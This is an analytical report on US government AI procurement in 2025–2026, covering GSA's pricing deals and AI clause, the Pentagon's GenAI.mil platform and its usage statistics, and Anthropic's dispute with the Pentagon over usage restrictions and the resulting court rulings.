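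Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wrote in August 2026 that a small group of power users can drive most of the cost, so successful adoption also becomes "a budgeting challenge". Gartner, another research firm, found that costs are hard to predict because vendors aren't open about how they count and bill tokens. OpenAI has promised usage estimates and spending controls, which should help agencies avoid unexpected costs. But an agency that hits its spending limit in August may have to stop using the tool until October.

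GSA said the OpenAI agreement gives agencies more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing". But the discount is a percentage, so what agencies pay also depends on OpenAI's standard prices and which models employees choose.

### The rules for buying AI

On April 3, 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda setting the general rules for how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22).

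M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI more thoroughly and keep monitoring it. It defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. The definition covers a model whose assessment largely decides a veteran's disability claim, but not a chatbot that helps draft a press release. An employee can use the same $1 chatbot for both tasks, so the agency can't judge the risk from the product alone.

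M-25-22 covers a purchase from start to finish. Before the award, an agency should bring together its technical, legal, privacy and budget experts, research the market, and encourage proposals with transparent prices and with data and models it could move elsewhere. OMB also encourages agencies to test products at this stage, using data the vendor can't see. The contract should cover the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and vendor lock-in. After the award, the agency must authorize the system before using it and monitor its performance. If the agency decides not to renew, it should make sure the vendor respects the agreed data rights.

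GSA said its OneGov deals supported both memoranda. Free testing before a purchase fits M-25-22, but the requirement to protect against lock-in is harder to meet with a temporary price. An agency that orders from an existing contract also has less say over the terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get generative AI for disaster planning because a new one would have taken too long. Officials told GAO that they therefore couldn't require the vendor to test and improve the system after the award.

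An agency that buys through OneGov therefore depends heavily on the terms GSA has written for everyone. GSA spent much of 2026 working on a standard AI clause. An early draft in March would have let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. Under that draft, a federal police force could have used Claude to help decide whom to investigate where the law allowed it, even though Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids that use.

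Most of the later argument was about other terms. GSA published a revised proposal in June and received more than 75 comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). One dispute was over who should be responsible when a company sells a service that uses another company's model. Palantir said it couldn't take responsibility for models it did not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no contact with the government and never see its data. Those publishers couldn't meet the clause's conditions, it argued, so agencies would be unable to buy services that used their models.

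This dispute also concerns lock-in. More than 230 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had defended open-weight models in a July letter, arguing that they help users avoid depending on a single provider. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the publisher later charges for new ones. A clause excluding such models would have strengthened the position of the labs behind the $1 deals.

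GSA issued the clause around the start of October 2026 as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the standard regulation while formal rulemaking continues. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, noted that the clause included changes some industry groups had asked for.

The best-known change concerned political bias. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA's drafts of the clause had included these principles. The October version drops the list but still requires contractors to supply related documentation and testing methods on request. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the government keeps the right to test models for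 "unsolicited ideological content".

That article's title comes from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, who thought the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more worried. She said testing for bias is sensible, but officials could call any content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with the supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also saw some room for officials to pressure vendors, though less than in the earlier drafts. The worry seems justified, because a company with many federal customers might change its model to avoid a dispute, and the public often uses the same model.

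The clause protects the documents that employees enter and also information about how the government uses AI. Tillipman had proposed testing whether data is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work this out from many records even if no single record shows it. The final definition uses nearly the same tests. Suppose a supplier's logs show that tax investigators have suddenly asked thousands of questions about one industry. Even though no single question is secret, together they reveal where the investigators are looking.

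Standard terms won't help much if agencies don't learn from using them, and GAO found that agencies mostly weren't learning. Its April 2026 report examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, GSA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and 44 related contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025. The sample is too small to represent the whole government and largely predates OneGov, which GAO reviewed in less depth. Still, officials at all four agencies described similar difficulties, including too few technical experts, unclear rights to data and a lack of good tests.

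Prices were another difficulty. The Army turned down one company's offer to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Officials also warned that buyers tend to budget for training a model but forget the computing power needed to run it for years, so an agency may adopt a system it can't afford to keep.

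None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, although M-25-22 directs agencies to share such knowledge through GSA's online repository. Veterans Affairs retired a system that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking because its improvement was too small to justify the cost. The officials responsible did not write down any lessons, even though the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings, but did not document this for colleagues who might use the same contract.

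GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect these lessons and send them to the repository, and all four agreed. Records of how employees used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini when the tools cost a dollar or less would be especially useful, because agencies now have to estimate what the same work will cost at per-token prices.

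## GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's shared AI platform

The Pentagon put the labs' tools on one website, GenAI.mil, while civilian agencies each had to order them for themselves. The site opened on December 9, 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. For almost nine months, Google's Gemini was its only frontier model. By September 2026 about 1.7 million people had used the platform, mostly for office work, but the Pentagon had published very little about how accurate the results were or what the computing cost.

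### The launch

Users need a common access card, the Pentagon's standard identity card, and a computer on its unclassified network to log in, according to Lopez (2025) in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. The platform is authorized at Impact Level 5, so staff can enter controlled unclassified information but nothing secret. A green banner at the top of the page reminds them what they may share. The Pentagon arranged AI for its secret networks separately.

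The Pentagon promised in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025) that two features would "dramatically" reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. One is retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a supply sergeant uploads a maintenance manual and asks how often to inspect a pump. The software finds the passages about inspections and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. The other feature checks answers against Google Search. Both should help, but a model can still misread the right passage, and the site tells users to double-check everything.

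Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the platform in a memo to all personnel (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). He told them to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and wanted AI to be part of their daily routine, or "battle rhythm". Some Pentagon employees had already seen a pop-up invitation and wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test. Posters around the building then assured them that the tool was real.

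The Pentagon told its personnel to use AI before much of the training was available. It offered free training from the start, but a week after the launch, sources told DefenseScoop that it had yet to release comprehensive guides or formal training. Some of the people Hegseth expected to use the models daily may never have used one before.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at the launch that the platform's main purposes were organizational work, intelligence and warfighting. Nearly all the uses that officials have described since then are organizational work. By June 2026 Michael was describing the typical user as "the average employee", rather than troops in Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.

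### Why Google was first

The Pentagon had agreements with all four labs but started with Google. In Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public sector business, credited the design of the company's cloud. A cloud company that builds physically separate data centers for government customers has to bring each new product into them and get it approved there. Google instead uses software to separate government work within its commercial cloud, which Dahut said lets it get its commercial products accredited faster than competitors.

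Some evidence supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable model, reached GenAI.mil in April 2026, eight weeks after commercial customers got it. Dahut also said that no other cloud provider could have launched to 500,000 users in the first week with no downtime. That claim is harder to credit because no other provider had the chance to try.

### The long wait for ChatGPT and Grok

Officials said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join the platform, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026.

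| Addition | Announced for the platform | Target date | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | December 9, 2025 | Same day | December 9, 2025 |
| Grok for Government | December 2025 | Early 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
| ChatGPT Mil | February 9, 2026 | Early July 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
| Google's Agent Designer | March 10, 2026 | Same day | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | Same month | April 2026 |
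| Claude | December 2025 | "Soon" | Never added |

Security approval is the most likely reason for ChatGPT's delay. In mid-June, OpenAI official Mohammed Husain forecast a launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reported that this date depended on certification at Impact Level 5. When the product launched, Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that it had gone through months of security testing. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon seems to have explained what took longer than expected.

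There is even less evidence about Grok. Its early 2026 target comes from a blog post, Intelligibberish's *The Pentagon Gave 3 Million People an AI Chatbot* (2026), which is a weak source. The Pentagon eventually launched the product under the supplier name Starshield AI. Both products opened on the same day, so the platform itself may have needed work before it could add a second supplier, or officials may have wanted a single launch.

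ChatGPT took 29 weeks to go from announcement to launch on GenAI.mil, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the platform eight weeks after its commercial release. The comparison favors Google, which was updating a service already on the platform, but it does show the advantage of an existing presence.

Claude never arrived because the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over usage restrictions.

### Agents that staff build themselves

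In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets employees build AI agents by describing tasks in ordinary English, without knowing how to program. Examples in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) include writing up action items from a team call, preparing notes to read before a meeting, and breaking a large project into a checklist with dates.

An office manager, for example, could write the instructions for the weekly meeting notes once, then give the agent new documents each week. Colleagues could use the agent too. The agents can handle the same sensitive unclassified data as the rest of the platform, and a badly designed one could repeat a mistake across many documents before anyone noticed.

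Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that staff had used the tool to build 100,000 agents within about two weeks. By late June the Pentagon put the number at "hundreds of thousands".

Many of these agents probably got little use. The research and engineering office counted more than 870,000 agent sessions in a LinkedIn post that CDO Magazine (2026) reported in May, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 100,000 agents. If some agents ran every day, many others must have been experiments that their makers tried once or twice. This is normal for a new tool that is free to the user, but it makes the number of agents a poor measure of how much work they do.

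### How many people use it

Most of the published user counts are cumulative, so they include anyone who has ever logged in and tried the platform.

| Date | Count | What officials said it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 500,000 | Users gained within a week of launch |
| February 9, 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users |
| March 10, 2026 | 1.2 million | Users since launch |
| April 23, 2026 | 1.2 million or 1.3 million | Users, according to two officials on the same day |
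| June 12, 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| July 2, 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.7 million | People who had used it, about 500,000 of them almost daily |
| September 24, 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

Michael announced Google's agents in March in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). By then, about 1.2 million people had sent the platform 40 million queries, and 26,000 had completed training. The March user count is the most useful of the early ones because it came with these query and training figures.

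That is about 33 queries per user over 13 weeks, or between two and three a week, which a person can easily send in ten minutes while editing one memo with a chatbot. Only about 2% of users had completed training, or fewer than 1% of everyone with access. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, so the low completion rate was at least partly due to a shortage of places. The Pentagon has since sent out a GenAI.mil Task Force to teach units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

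Users averaged 33 queries each, but a fairly small group may have used the platform regularly while everyone else rarely did. For example, if a fifth of the users sent four-fifths of the queries, those 240,000 people would have sent about 133 each over three months, or ten a week, and the other 960,000 would have sent about eight each over the whole period.

In May, CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million users, more than 57 million prompts and 6.9 million uploaded documents. If those figures were current, staff had sent about 1.6 million prompts a week since March, roughly half the earlier rate, even though there were more users. This decline may be overstated, because the user total matches one from late April and the other figures may be equally old. If they all date from April, the weekly rate was about 2.7 million, only slightly lower than before. Agents may also do in one session what used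 to take several prompts.

In June, Michael claimed that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users, which was almost certainly wrong. *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026) covered the talk in which he made the claim, and *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated it. But two weeks later, the Pentagon said that a total of 1.6 million people had used the platform since it opened. In September, Michael's deputy, James Mazol, put the number of near-daily users at about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

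Mazol's rough estimate of half a million "power users" would be about 17% of the people with access, a large share for a tool less than a year old. But at the March rate of about three million queries a week, half a million people could have averaged only about one query each per working day, even if nobody else had used the platform. So either use grew considerably by September, or his "power users" include people who use it quite lightly.

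The baseline is uncertain too. Michael said that only 80,000 people in the department were using AI in December 2025, while Mazol gave the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier.

The latest figure, reported by Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is a weekly total higher than the all-time total Mazol had given two days earlier. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have brought in new users, and Mazol's number may have been out of date, as it had barely changed since July. The Pentagon may also have counted anyone who tried all three models as three users. Until the Pentagon explains the figure, 1.7 million is the safer total.

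Officials disagree about how voluntary this use is. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov/FCW that the growth had been "organic" because the department doesn't prescribe how people use the tools. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's instruction to use AI every day, or with Glassman's remark that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Glassman also said the department had lost many good people through a deferred resignation program, and that the war with Iran had added to everyone's work. Some employees probably use the platform because they like it, and others because they have too much to do or their boss expects it. Glassman didn't expect everyone to use it, since the department employs many mechanics.

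### Output, errors and cost

Most of the evidence that GenAI.mil saves time is success stories that officials chose. Kliger's team told Nextgov/FCW about a user at Navy Recruiting Command who built an automated personnel database in three months instead of several years. The database would save an estimated ten weeks of labor a year. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time to draft descriptions of contract work "from weeks to hours", which helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding. These gains are believable, but nobody knows how many other projects failed or took just as long.

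Officials' favorite example of GenAI.mil's use is drafting reports to Congress. Michael described an employee who loads the papers into the platform and gets a draft in five hours instead of 200, but he was illustrating what users might say, not reporting a measurement. Glassman described a real case in which a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil and returned after a week with what the team itself called its best report in five years. He didn't name the report.

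Congress demanded about 1,400 of these reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Government Accountability Office data that Fortune (2026) cited. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time employees. That saving would be welcome but small for an organization of three million people. Congress relies on these reports to oversee the Pentagon, so some of the saved hours should go into checking them.

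The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an error rate for any of the models on the platform. Asked about mistakes, Michael said there was "risk in everything" and compared GenAI.mil to a web browser, which staff could also misuse if policies didn't forbid it. That comparison addresses misuse but not model errors, since a careful employee who follows every policy might still copy a confidently worded wrong answer into a memo.

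Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. His doubt is reasonable for total productivity, but the department could measure errors fairly easily. For instance, specialists could check a few hundred AI-assisted documents against their sources and compare them with documents that staff wrote alone.

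Costs are just as unclear. The Pentagon has requested close to $30 billion for fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure, but that covers far more than GenAI.mil. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because there isn't enough computing capacity. He wanted the department to match the size of the model to the task. A small model can fill in a travel form, and using the most powerful one wastes computing power that an analyst may need.

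### Replaceable suppliers or a new dependence?

A defense official told Vincent that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". The argument is that the Pentagon controls the website where staff use all three models, so if one company raised its price or imposed a condition the Pentagon disliked, officials could remove it and staff would still have the other two. The models all have the same security level, and an employee can put a question to Gemini and then to ChatGPT and Grok for what Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, called a second and third opinion.

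This improves on the first nine months, when removing Gemini would have left the platform nearly empty. It also lets officials compare models on their own work. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* noted that authorization at Impact Level 5 doesn't show which model is more accurate, so officials will need to make that comparison. Without published comparisons, most employees will probably stay with whichever model they learned first.

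Most GenAI.mil users started with Gemini, because Google was the only supplier on the platform while about 1.7 million people tried it. Google also runs regular training sessions and office hours there with the CDAO. Agents built in Agent Designer tie staff to Gemini more strongly than familiarity does because, as at civilian agencies, staff can't easily move them to another company's software. ChatGPT Mil and Grok have similar features, called custom GPTs and playbooks respectively, so adding suppliers also gives staff more company-specific tools to become attached to.

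The department is giving up some of its alternatives to GenAI.mil. Before the platform launched, staff who used generative AI often used models that the department had adapted itself, at the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Within two months of the launch, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. In June the CDAO announced that it would retire GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and move the data into GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise.

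The Pentagon still owns GAMECHANGER's documents and can load them into another company's system later, so the move creates less dependence on Google than the agents do. But staff will now search those documents with AI through a commercial supplier, whether Google or another company.

An official told Breaking Defense in February that the site might "potentially" add a fourth model. Judging by how long ChatGPT took, adding one could take half a year or more. The three companies already on the platform therefore compete with one another but have some protection from other suppliers.

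On balance, the portal has made each supplier easier to replace since August 2026, but it has also made the department more dependent on commercial frontier models as a group. How far this has gone depends partly on the share of queries that goes to each model, which the Pentagon hasn't released. If Google left, an employee who only asks questions could switch to ChatGPT the same day. An office that runs its weekly reporting through Gemini agents would need longer, and might have lost the people who used to do the work by hand.

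## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its exclusion

Claude never reached GenAI.mil because Anthropic refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept. In February and March 2026 the government ordered agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

### The "any lawful use" memo

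On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a memo to the department. R Street's *Tech leader* quotes his instruction that the department use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

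Defense One (2026) explained that under this language, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

The clause also affects how the two sides bargain. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law expert, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the government now has to justify adding oversight, and that this affects audit rights, data rights and testing in every AI purchase. A law article, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, adds that the clause makes the government responsible for managing the risks. That could work well in an agency with enough experts, but GAO had found too few at the Pentagon and three other agencies.

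"Lawful" still rules out many uses, since the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the law of war all apply. But the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first what these laws allow, and the public may never see their reasoning on classified programs.

### Two limits and the case for each side

When the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not its bans on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection but still prohibited those two uses, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

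The Intercept reports that the contract Anthropic refused was for classified networks. Both accounts may be right, because Hegseth's memo applied to all AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said Anthropic was drawing on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

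Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. If an agency lawfully bought location records for millions of phones and collected everyone's public posts, a team of analysts could use them to study only a few hundred people, but a model could compile a file on everyone in the data. He also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

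The reliability argument supports the limit on weapons much better than the one on surveillance, since a model that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic based the surveillance limit on a political judgment that the law has a gap and that a company should refuse to exploit it until Congress acts. Amodei made this case in a January essay that called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

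The Pentagon's main argument was that the elected president and Congress should make such judgments, not Amodei. In its view, the law already restricts surveillance and the use of force, and a supplier that adds its own conditions is in effect writing extra law for the military. If four labs did this, an officer might have to check four sets of rules. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

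Michael also objected on practical grounds, saying in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack from a swarm of drones can't wait for such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it.

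Anthropic replied that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that it had never objected to any particular operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This offer weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, because the Pentagon could avoid the limits by buying a different model.

Both sides probably overstated the effect of the limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy there, so the limits gave it little power over operations and protected the public less than one would expect from the dispute. They still had some value, because military lawyers generally try to follow contracts and Anthropic could withhold later models if it learned of a breach.

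### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. His memo had given the department until early July to put the new language into its contracts.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the act is for products essential to national defense and the designation is for products too dangerous to use. They made more sense as bargaining, since either one would end Anthropic's existing arrangement. The designation was easier to carry out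 because it needed some paperwork, while using the act this way would have raised the unsettled question of whether an unrestricted Claude is a new product.

Amodei refused in public on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

President Trump responded on his social network at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition.

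A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

Read literally, these orders applied to far more than military software. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the text of a March court decision, gives two examples. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defense contractor.

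GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi that day and, according to the law firm Goodwin, removed the company from the Multiple Award Schedule. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security had moved to cut off Claude. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used Claude.

The Pentagon produced its formal justification after the announcement. Michael signed a four-page memo on March 2, Hegseth made the official determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

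Talks were still going on the morning of March 4, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Two days earlier, in his memo, he had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the designation was mainly meant to pressure the company.

The talks then failed. That same day, The Information published an internal message in which Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. Its publication can't have helped the talks, though no public evidence shows that it ended them.

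### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the laws were separate authorities.

The older law, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers could give enemies a way into military networks. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. He must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

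The newer law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk is broader and doesn't depend on an adversary. A company normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth excluded Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
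| Early ruling | Designation blocked, March 26 | Request to suspend designation denied, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude. The administration then removed the designation and allowed government staff and contractors to keep using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026).

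The Washington court was more cautious and left the section 4713 designation in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of the Pentagon, while civilian agencies could do business with it again.

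In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. Much of the evidence for the last point came from Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

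The government's lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin didn't believe it. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, and the record shows no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The timing alone doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic's final refusal was also new. The wording of the memo and the two announcements is better evidence, since Trump and Hegseth spent much of their posts attacking the company's ideology.

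The Pentagon's technical case had also weakened. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses said that a deployed model doesn't change and that the company can't access it, alter it or switch it off. A new version has to pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before anyone can use it. The government offered no evidence against this and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly build its moral and policy views into a future model. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

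Lin ruled for Anthropic on several other grounds. The Pentagon had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no warning and no chance to correct the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. Section 3252 targets covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. Hegseth had not explained which milder measures he had considered. The government also admitted that no law let him forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected the claim that the president had violated the separation of powers.

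On September 25 the Washington court upheld the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, Hegseth was responsible for weighing the dangers of new technology and had acted within the law and the Constitution. The holding covered the use of Claude by both the Pentagon and its contractors. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

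The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The government had told the Washington court that the two designations were distinct, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin asked whether there was any reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its models, while the majority asked whether the Pentagon had enough support to treat Claude as a risk. The majority apparently didn't require evidence that Anthropic meant harm. This is a normal approach to security, since a supplier's continued access can be reason enough to reject it without evidence of bad intent.

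The problem with this reasoning is that every lab, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, trains the models it supplies and could hide something in them. A defender of the ruling could answer that Anthropic had a motive the others lacked, because only Anthropic had said it would hold to its limits against the Pentagon's wishes. But on that view, refusing a contract term turns an ordinary supplier into a security risk, which leaves a company little room to negotiate.

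Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It said the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, shares part of this concern. It warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

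Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are not many, and appeals courts rarely grant requests for full-court review, so the prediction is an informed guess. The court doesn't appear to have answered by early December. The government was expected to appeal the August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), so that ruling may not be final either.

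### Moving the military off Claude

The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump's order. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". This didn't break the ban, because Trump and Hegseth had both allowed six months for the transition. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was dangerous to use. Commanders evidently thought losing Claude mid-war would be worse than continuing to use it.

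The reported use didn't necessarily break Anthropic's limits, because a model can suggest targets while people decide whether to strike, which isn't lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had little way of checking. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

Claude was hard to remove partly because much of the military used it inside other companies' software, especially Palantir's Maven. As at civilian agencies, changing models meant rebuilding and retesting whatever staff had tuned to the old one. Contractors also had to find where they had used Claude in their own products. Goodwin advised them to wait for a written change to their contracts before doing anything drastic.

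The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the Maven and other Palantir work had been finished "months ago". The department had narrowly missed its first deadline. Lin's injunction may have slowed the move by suspending one of the two designations.

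The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it met the October target. Michael didn't explain what the 90% measured. If it was the share of systems, the remaining 10% could include a few large ones that are especially hard to change.

Michael said the move had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is plausible because the replacements were newer models.

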